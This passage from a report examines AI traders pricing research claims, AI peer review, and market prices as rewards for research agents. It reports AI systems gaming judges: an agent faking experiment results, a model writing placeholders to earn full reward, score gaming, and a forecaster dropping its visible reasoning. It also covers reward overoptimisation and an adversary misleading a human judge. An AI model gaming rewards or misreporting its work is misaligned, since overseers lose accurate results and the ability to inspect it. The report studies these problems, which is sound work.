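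The answers may also have leaked to the forecasters. Takagi says that each claim's file included the agent's confidence and the claim's status, and that the forecasters read the full file. However, their scores suggest that they made little use of any leaked answers.

Takagi highlights one claim as a surprising discovery because it counted as verified despite a price of only 0.28. The agent's confidence in the claim was 0.78. Takagi reports no outside test, so the forecasters may have been right and the agent overconfident. Takagi acknowledges the circularity and the problem of using a single model. The experiment shows that such a market is cheap, at under 50 cents in total, but it provides almost no evidence that the prices are accurate.

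### How AI reviewers score AI-written papers

Peer review offers more evidence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how conferences have begun using AI reviewers on a large scale. But a review score is only loosely comparable to a price, because it combines soundness with novelty, importance and clarity, and no later test shows whether it was right.

Developers often check AI reviewers against acceptance decisions. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a system that both writes and reviews papers. Its reviewer predicted acceptance with 69% balanced accuracy, compared with 66% for people. Acceptance doesn't show whether a finding would replicate, but these studies are still useful for a market because anything in a text that raises an unsound paper's score could also raise its price.

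*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human-written submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with 100 papers that DeepSeek models wrote on the same topics. A DeepSeek model reviewed all 200. The AI paper scored higher in 66% of the pairs and lower in 26%, and the reviewer accepted 78% of the AI papers, compared with 49% of the human ones. But the AI papers' results were not real, because the research agent had saved time by predicting what its experiments would show instead of running them.

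People who compared 15 of the pairs preferred the human paper in 57% of judgments and the AI paper in 33%. Li and colleagues had chosen the pairs with the largest gaps in AI scores, where the AI reviewer was most likely to have overrated one of the papers, so people and the AI reviewer may usually disagree less. In a better test, which kept the content fixed, a language model polished 40% of the text of human papers, and their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10. Reviewers built on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 also preferred the AI papers, so DeepSeek favouring its own writing doesn't fully explain the preference. A pricer from another company might also overrate machine-written prose.

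Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for the same preference in over 125,000 real pairs of papers and reviews, using word frequencies to detect AI-assisted text. They measured leniency as how much higher AI-assisted reviews scored a paper than human reviews did. Among papers that had received both kinds of review, the extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers was 0.10 points, which was not statistically significant overall or at any level of paper quality. The raw ICLR averages showed a larger difference, with leniency of 0.25 points towards human papers and 0.63 towards AI-assisted papers, an extra 0.38, but these averages compare different papers.

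Sharma and colleagues' explanation is that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak. Only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers fell into each quality group, so the analysis could have missed a modest preference. Still, their explanation undermines the simplest reading of Li and colleagues' result, that AI reviewers recognise and reward AI authors. The reviewers may instead be poor at marking down weak work, which hiding authorship would not fix.

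Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers without human help. It gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, whatever their quality. An operator could turn scores into prices by looking up how often papers with each score replicated, but this works only if good and bad papers get different scores.

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) found that disclosing AI authorship can lower a paper's score. The researchers took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027, changed only the statement about how AI had been used, and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers. All six gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work, by 0.2 to 4.1 points on a ten-point scale. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. None gave significantly lower ratings when it said that AI had helped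 with writing, code or research.

Leysen and colleagues see this as bias, since the papers were otherwise identical. It is less clear that doing the same when pricing a claim would be a mistake. If AI-written claims replicate less often than human ones, a forecaster should take that into account, just as it uses the base rate for a p-value. But there is no good estimate of that difference yet, so the reviewers had little basis for choosing a particular discount. An operator could hide authorship until enough AI-written claims have resolved to estimate the difference.

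A small discount can matter a lot when a funder ranks claims by price. One of the six reviewers, Jev, gives a probability for each possible rating, so Leysen and colleagues could rank papers by either its most likely rating or its average one. Suppose a conference accepts the top 27% of papers, and one accepted paper then discloses that an agent did the research. That paper was 13 percentage points more likely to lose its place than if Jev had reviewed it again without the disclosure, when papers were ranked by most likely rating. The difference was 77 points when they were ranked by average rating, which moves with every small change in the probabilities. Prices also move in small steps, so a ranking by price could be just as sensitive.

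The six reviewers disagreed widely about the same papers. Their average ratings ranged from 3.95 to 8.43, and the rank correlations between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Recalibration could correct the differences in average rating, but an operator would still not know which reviewer's ranking to trust.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar disagreement at a conference where AI agents were both lead authors and first reviewers. On a six-point scale, GPT-5 gave 253 papers an average score of 2.3, Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 4.2. An automated check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of the papers. Human experts read only the 79 papers with the highest AI scores, so the results cannot show how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

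Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *BadScientist* that AI reviewers accepted many deliberately unsound papers written by AI, often even after raising concerns about the papers' integrity. A market operator should therefore check that agents lower their forecasts when they report a serious problem.

### When AI also runs the replication

In a market with human replicators, a shared blind spot eventually costs traders money, because some of the claims they overpriced fail to replicate. That may not happen if an AI system also runs the replication. This problem is most likely in machine learning, because an AI agent can often rerun an experiment there in hours.

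Suppose a research agent claims that a new training method makes a model more accurate, but its code accidentally puts some test questions in the training data. An AI pricer misses the mistake and raises the price to 0.90. A third AI system then writes its own code for the replication, makes the same mistake and finds the same improvement. The contract pays 1, so the traders who bought make a profit, and the market's Brier score for the claim is an excellent 0.01.

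A trader who spotted the mistake and bet against it would lose money. With b = 100, moving the price from 0.90 to 0.20 costs about 150 points, and the trader would get nothing back.

The table continues the earlier example, in which 16 of 76 claims are flawed. It assumes that the AI replicator has the research agent's blind spots and misses the same flaws as the pricer with those blind spots.

| Pricer | Flawed claims accepted | Errors on record, independent replications | Errors on record, AI replications |
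|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 6.4 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| Shares the agent's blind spots | 14.4 | 14.4 | 0 |

When AI replications settle the markets, the worse pricer has a perfect record, and most of the errors recorded against the better one are for flawed claims that it correctly rejected but the replicator passed. An operator who gave larger budgets to the traders with the best records would therefore give more money to the worse pricer.

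More rounds of checking may not help either. Jin and colleagues had models answer questions, then check and revise their answers for five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the question set, the models ended up accepting a wrong answer in 67% to 96% of the cases where their first answer was wrong. They corrected at most 6%.

### Comparing the safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to have models from other families price the claims. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested 11 AI reviewing systems, some of which were the same model with different settings. The best system caught 71, and all 11 together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no more errors than running it once, so the improvement came from using different systems.

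If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information that a careful reader should ask for. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of preregistration and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Some errors are harder to catch than others, which explains part of the overlap, but current model families also seem to share a weakness in noticing missing information.

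Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms from AI reviewers built on three companies' models overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Many of the AI criticisms were good, so some of the overlap is agreement about real problems, but three companies' models still provide less variety than three people do.

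A more specific question can also help. Jin and colleagues' models did better when they had to check one visible detail that would show whether an answer was wrong. The check caught 24% of the wrong answers they had accepted, but also rejected 12% of the correct ones. For the nap claim, an operator could ask "When did each group take the recall test?" instead of "Is the design sound?" But someone has to think of the specific question, and a model with the same blind spot as the author may not.

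An operator could measure shared blind spots without waiting for replications by planting false claims that had passed the research agent's own check. Of 30 such claims, the independent pricer in the example would catch about 18, and the one that shared the agent's blind spots would catch about three. The operator would also have to include sound claims, since a pricer that gave every claim a low price would catch all 30.

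Realistic errors are hard to write. The errors in Litvak's first set were so easy to spot that the test was useless, and even the final set may not resemble the errors in real papers. If the operator asks a language model to write the errors, they may all be kinds that language models already check for. The operator must also remove the planted claims before anyone can mistake them for research.

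A proof checker is a much stronger safeguard for mathematical claims. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether the author and the pricer share a blind spot about a step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original claim. Most research claims can't be proved this way, but programs can check parts of them. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, Claude caught 79% of the planted numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it could also run code, though it still had to choose which numbers to check.

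The result of a physical experiment doesn't depend on any model's judgment, at least if the equipment and analysis are sound. Experiments are slow and expensive, but they are the best protection against a false claim that everyone believes. A replication can still repeat a flaw in the original design. Suppose a study finds that naps improve recall, but the people who stayed awake took the test later in the day. If the replication uses the same schedule, the difference may well appear again. The contract would pay, and the market would have priced the replication correctly, but the claim that naps improve recall could still be false. Human replicators can make this mistake too, so someone should look for design flaws before the market opens.

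Human audits add variety, but people miss many errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which one of 79 human reviews found a flaw the experimenters had inserted. The teams in Brodeur and colleagues' reproduction experiment missed about 85% of the known errors. If auditors also missed about 85% of the flawed claims among 100 accepted ones, they would find about three when the pricer shared the agent's blind spots and one or two when it didn't. That difference is too small for an operator to tell the two pricers apart.

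Auditors' time would be better spent on the system that runs the replications, because a single mistake there can settle many contracts wrongly. For example, auditors could give it claims that physical experiments have already shown to be false and check whether it confirms them.

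## Market prices as rewards for AI researchers

A replication often takes a year, which is too slow for a developer who wants to teach a research agent which of its claims were good. AI traders can price a claim in minutes. Instead of waiting for replications, the developer could have the traders price the agent's claims and use those prices as its reward.

A developer can use a market price as a reward in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the agent writes many claims and the developer keeps only the one with the highest price, which leaves the agent unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the agent so that it writes more of whatever earned a high price. Either method can cause a Goodhart effect, in which a measure becomes less accurate because someone is optimising it.

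Nobody has yet reported training a research agent on market prices. Takagi used prices only to sort claims. The evidence so far comes from systems that developers trained or selected using other imperfect judges.

### Choosing the claim with the highest price

Even honest traders will overprice the winner of a large enough contest. Suppose the quality of claims follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each trader's estimate equals the claim's quality plus an error, which also has a variance of 1. The price is the average of ten traders' estimates, on the same scale as quality. (A real market would convert it to a probability.)

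Let V be the variance of the average error. By the formula for correlated errors, V is 0.10 if the ten traders are independent and 0.73 if their errors correlate at 0.70. The variance of the price is then 1 + V. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning price averages 2.51 × √(1 + V). Error supplies a share V/(1 + V) of the price's variance, and on average it supplies the same share of the winning price:

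overstatement = 2.51 × V / √(1 + V)

| Error correlation among ten traders | Winning price | Winner's true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.63 | 2.39 | 0.24 |
| 0.40 | 3.03 | 2.08 | 0.95 |
| 0.70 | 3.30 | 1.91 | 1.39 |

The 0.70 is Begin and colleagues' figure for quiz questions, so the last row is only an illustration. Even with a million such traders, the overstatement would be 1.35.

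Selection is still worthwhile, since the winner in the last row is 1.91 standard deviations better than the average claim. Choosing from 10,000 claims instead of 100 would raise the winner's quality to 2.93, but the overstatement in its price would grow to 2.14.

An operator who knew V could correct the price by dividing it by 1 + V, which would reduce 3.30 to 1.91. But an operator who wrongly assumed that the traders were independent would reduce it only to 3.00.

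### When the agent learns what raises the price

The calculation assumes that pricing errors are random across claims, which stops being true once the agent trains on the price. Suppose one draft in 20 leaves out an awkward limitation, which raises its price by 1 standard deviation without making the claim any better. Best-of-n selection picks these drafts too often but doesn't change how often the agent writes them. Reinforcement learning can make the agent write them more often. If every draft eventually leaves out the limitation, the average price rises by 0.95 standard deviations and quality stays the same. If the agent also stops running the checks that reveal limitations, quality falls.

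Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model, which scores answers, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then trained a language model to score well on the smaller ones. The large model's scores for the language model's answers, which counted as the truth, rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's scores kept rising.

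For best-of-n selection, the true score followed the formula

true score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the outputs after and before optimisation, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. For reinforcement learning the formula was d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning moved the model much further for the same improvement, though it reached a somewhat higher peak before the decline.

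Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that had become unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the model may keep giving them higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping. Random error can't explain the fall, because in the selection example a higher price always means higher expected quality, even at a correlation of 0.70.

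Their experiment used ordinary prompts and a model in place of the truth, so the exact curves may not apply to research. They also didn't capture deliberate manipulation, because their language models weren't capable enough, and they warn that the trends may break down with models that are capable of it.

More data makes a reward model safer to optimise against, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise it by about 29%. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. If something similar holds for AI traders that learn from past replications, even a hundredfold increase in replications would only modestly increase how far a developer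 could safely optimise an AI researcher against the traders' prices.

### Research agents trained on AI judgements

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. An AI judge rewarded an idea if it matched the method of an accepted conference paper on the same question. In early versions, the model padded its ideas or kept them vague. It also learned to write a placeholder, such as "... the answer part ...", where the idea should have been. Because the judge had the paper's abstract, it filled in the missing idea while reasoning, found that the result matched the abstract and gave the full reward.

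The model could have found this trick just by trying many outputs and repeating the ones that were rewarded, without understanding the judge. An AI trader could make a mistake similar to the judge's if it reads a vague research claim and imagines a sound experiment behind it.

Salimi and colleagues replaced the single judge with two analysts who debate each idea and an evaluator who decides. On 177 expert-labelled examples, the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward rose from 85% to 100%, but the new panel rewarded only 30% of the deserving ideas. It therefore rewarded at most 53 examples, too few to rule out that about 6% of its rewards would be undeserved in a larger sample. The researchers had also tested each change to the judge on the same examples, which makes the perfect score less convincing.

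The training seems to have helped. Experts rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a five-point scale, and gave the trained model 3.43 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the original model. The trained model also scored higher for effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). Some of the gain may come from selection, because the trained model chose the best of ten attempts.

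Two other projects use rewards that are closer to a market price, because they predict something that takes years to observe. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) and Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, each trained a model to predict citation impact and then used its predictions to reward an idea generator. Both report that their generators produced ideas with higher estimated impact than the comparison models did. They had to rely on estimates because the new ideas had no citations yet. To make their test less circular, Kale and colleagues used a separate judging procedure that compared each idea with historical ideas for the same goal, weighted by how well cited those were. Citations are also a poor substitute for replication, since a false finding can attract many citations.

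Selecting on a score doesn't always make cheating worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a research agent's supporting software and kept the versions with better grades. On a different type of task, the share of cases in which the agent gamed its score fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for a version designed by people. The system's designers had separated the signal that guided the agent's work from the one used to choose which versions to keep. The test had only 38 cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result is evidence that this separation can reduce cheating.

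Forecasts are safer when used only to choose which experiments to run. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) proposes this use for agents that have more ideas than they can test. Running the chosen experiment then shows whether its forecast was too high.

### What the traders are paid for

Traders can protect the loop if they profit from correcting inflated prices. In the earlier example of a claim priced at 0.70 with a 40% chance of replicating, a trader who corrects the price expects to earn about 19 points when the replication settles the market. If each contract instead paid the last trader's price, and the other traders pushed the price back to 0.70, the same correction would lose about 18 points.

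A trader whose pay depends on a later price therefore has to predict how other traders will value a claim. If the others all favor claims written in confident prose, the trader profits by favoring them too. If a research agent then learned to write that way, no trader would bet against its claims, even those who knew that the confident prose was not evidence.

Traders are paid at resolution, which gives them a reason not to overprice claims, but they sometimes do. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) examined 6,150 online markets on whether people would achieve their own goals. Prices were about 4 percentage points too high, compared with about 1 point in other markets, even though the people making these claims were not being trained with the price as a reward.

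Developers can create the same problem by training the traders themselves on market prices. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats prices as the best available substitute for true probabilities when it doesn't use outcomes. That is reasonable in heavily traded markets on world events, but prices in replication markets have been much less accurate. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using prices only alongside real outcomes, because a forecaster trained on prices alone will struggle to outperform the market.

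Training can also make a trader harder to inspect. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model earned rewards for picking the better of two research ideas. Late in one training run, it stopped reasoning and wrote only the nine tokens (short pieces of text) needed to answer. The paper calls this reward hacking. The model's rewards recovered to roughly their earlier level, so its choices may have been no worse. But an operator could no longer read why it preferred an idea.

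### Predicting what a person would conclude

Some claims may never get a decisive test. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a way to train a model on such claims. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a person will conclude after hearing the arguments. A second model, the adversary, gives the person an argument meant to move their conclusion as far as possible from that forecast. The predictor then makes a new forecast, and the process repeats until the forecasts stop changing.

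For the nap claim, the adversary might first point to the low p-value, then reveal that the people who stayed awake took the recall test later in the day. The predictor acts as a market maker whose forecast is the price, and the adversary as a trader who can change the outcome it bets on. If the price is stable, no remaining argument should change the person's mind.

The proposal needs an adversary that maximizes only its reward for the current step. Suppose that reward is the size of the change in the forecast, and the full evidence would move the forecast from 0.50 to 0.70. An adversary that gave all the evidence at once would earn 0.20. One that planned ahead could first mislead the person into lowering the forecast to 0.30 and then correct the mistake, earning 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60. Hubinger thinks training could prevent such planning, because an overseer would only have to detect whether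 a model plans over several steps at all.

Hubinger's proposal also needs people to eventually find true arguments more convincing than false ones. He acknowledges that they might not, and hopes that cross-examining the adversary and inspecting its internal workings would expose lies. A commenter on the proposal objects that the person has to reach the right answer from the arguments, whereas the judge of a debate between two AI systems only has to decide which argument is better.

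*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) has since applied market making to groups of language-model agents. If the market price were used to reward a research agent, the reward would measure how well the agent's claims survive argument. That is a better measure than how well the claims read at first sight, but a claim can survive every argument anyone thinks of and still fail to replicate.

### Markets that settle without a test

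Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that never needs the true answer. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and each earlier trader earns

b [r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

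where p is the price before the trade, q the price after it and r the last forecast. This is the LMSR's expected profit, with r in place of the true probability.

A trader near the end could gain by misleading the last trader, so the final k traders get a flat fee instead of a payment based on their score. To have about 40 scored traders and 10 on flat fees, the operator would close the market with a 2% chance after each forecast. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the closing time has to be random because the last trader has great power over everyone's pay and must not know they are last until it is too late to use that power.

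Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that traders are rational, start from the same beliefs, and each have some information. It also assumes that each trader's information is independent of the others' once the true answer is known. With enough independent information from later traders, the last forecast becomes a good substitute for the truth, and one trader's lie has little effect on it.

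Copies of one model reading the same paper break that assumption of independence. If they all overrate the same kind of claim, the last trader will too, and an honest sceptic will lose money. The design pays nothing when every trader repeats the same number regardless of the evidence, but it still rewards the first trader to raise the price because of a misleading feature that the others also react to.

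The designers had not tested their market on people or AI agents, and they call such tests the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls a self-resolving market, which pays traders according to its own final price, "a bubble without a fundamental value". One replication market ended up paying traders this way because the replications took too long. It predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but the same review notes that the traders had expected an ordinary market, so this accuracy is not evidence of how well self-resolving markets work.

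*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) is more optimistic, and proposes play-money markets on scientific hypotheses, settled by a random draw in which "true" wins with a probability equal to the final price. It argues that participants would share their evidence by chat and trade as if the truth settled the market, but acknowledges that part of the argument is not fully formal. Applying this design to AI traders that a research agent is training against would be risky, because the draw does not depend on whether the claim is true.

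### Paying on resolution

The most direct fix is to reward both the traders and the research agent only after a real test. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains forecasters this way, using a logarithmic score based on what happened. Forecasters can practise on past events because the training hides information dated after the forecast. A research agent can't practise this way on genuinely new claims, because they have no past results.

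The wait also makes prices less accurate. In the experiments for *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, a two-year horizon led AI agents to trade less, and accuracy fell. Paying interest on the agents' positions removed most of this loss. An operator could therefore pay interest to keep traders active in a market on a distant replication, but the research agent would still have to wait for its reward.

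### Random audits

An operator who can't test every claim can test a random sample and scale up the rewards. Suppose the operator tests each claim with probability a. The agent receives 1/a if a tested claim replicates, and nothing otherwise. If a share q of its claims would replicate, its average reward is a × q × 1/a = q, the same as if the operator tested everything. The variance, however, is

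q/a − q²

instead of q(1 − q).

Suppose the agent can write plain claims, which replicate 60% of the time and sell for 0.60, or polished ones, which replicate 40% of the time and sell for 0.70. Rewarding it with the price would teach it to write polished claims. Suppose the operator instead audits one claim in 30, about the share that SCORE planned to replicate directly, and gives the agent 30 points if an audited claim replicates and nothing otherwise. A polished claim then earns 0.40 on average, but the variance of its reward is 0.40 × 30 − 0.16, or 11.84, which is 49 times the 0.24 from testing every claim.

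The operator can reduce this variance by starting from the price. The agent receives the price as a reward for every claim, plus 30 × (outcome − price) if the claim is audited. For a polished claim, the reward would be 0.70 − 21, or −20.3, if it failed its audit and 9.7 if it passed. The average reward for polished claims is still 0.40. The table shows how many claims of each kind the agent would need to write before the difference in average reward reached two standard errors.

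| Reward | Average, plain | Average, polished | Claims of each kind needed | Tests of each kind needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price alone | 0.60 | 0.70 | Favours the wrong kind | 0 |
| Test every claim | 0.60 | 0.40 | 48 | 48 |
| Audit one in 30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | about 2,950 | about 98 |
| Price corrected by audits | 0.60 | 0.40 | about 1,700 | about 57 |

Correcting the price with audits takes only slightly more tests than testing every claim, but it requires 35 times as many claims. This suits an AI agent, which can write claims with little effort. But if the agent receives the price now and the correction a year later, it spends the year learning to polish its claims. Withholding the whole reward until the audits finish would avoid this but lose the speed that made the price attractive.

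The operator could audit expensive-looking claims more often, provided that every claim has some chance of being tested and each reward is scaled by that claim's own audit probability. At one audit in five, the variance for polished claims would be about 8 times that of full testing. The operator must also draw the sample after the agent has finished, or the agent could be careful only with the claims it expects someone to check. Audits help only if the test is sound, and an AI replicator with the same blind spots as the agent can't guarantee that.

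### Hidden or changing traders

Hiding the traders from the agent makes their quirks harder to learn, and replacing them makes what the agent has learned out of date. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that replacing the reward model k times during reinforcement learning would raise the final true score by βd log k. Replacement reduces the damage from outputs unlike the training data, but not the overstatement that comes from selecting on noise.

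New traders also help less if they share the existing traders' errors. In the selection example with a correlation of 0.70, a fresh panel of the same model would still overprice the winner by 1.33 standard deviations, compared with 1.39 for the panel that chose it. A fresh panel from other model families, with errors correlated at 0.40 with the first panel's, would overprice the winner by 0.76 standard deviations. A second panel from other families is therefore a useful check before anyone acts on a price, but it does not replace a test.

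A trader could also learn alongside the model it trades against. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) trains a language model against a small trader network that profits when the model's probabilities contradict one another. The method also scores the model on questions with known answers. In theory, the training should not make the model worse at its main task, but in one experiment it did when the known answers were left out. A trader that looks only for contradictions would also miss a false claim that is consistent with the model's other probabilities.

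### Rewarding claims that prove the price wrong

An operator could instead set the agent's reward to the outcome minus the price. A polished claim would then lose 0.30 on average (0.40 − 0.70), and a plain one would break even. A claim that has a 60% chance of replicating but sells for 0.30 would earn 0.30 on average. This removes the reward for making claims look better to traders, and encourages the agent to look for true results that they don't expect.

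The reward also gives the agent a reason to undersell sound results. The agent could describe a result badly or leave out its strongest evidence, so that the price is too low and the reward is larger when the claim replicates. To discourage this, the operator could have a separate program write the description from the full data and code, which would give the agent less control over what the traders read. The average reward for a correctly priced claim is also zero, however useful the claim is, so a developer would need another way to reward solid but unsurprising work.
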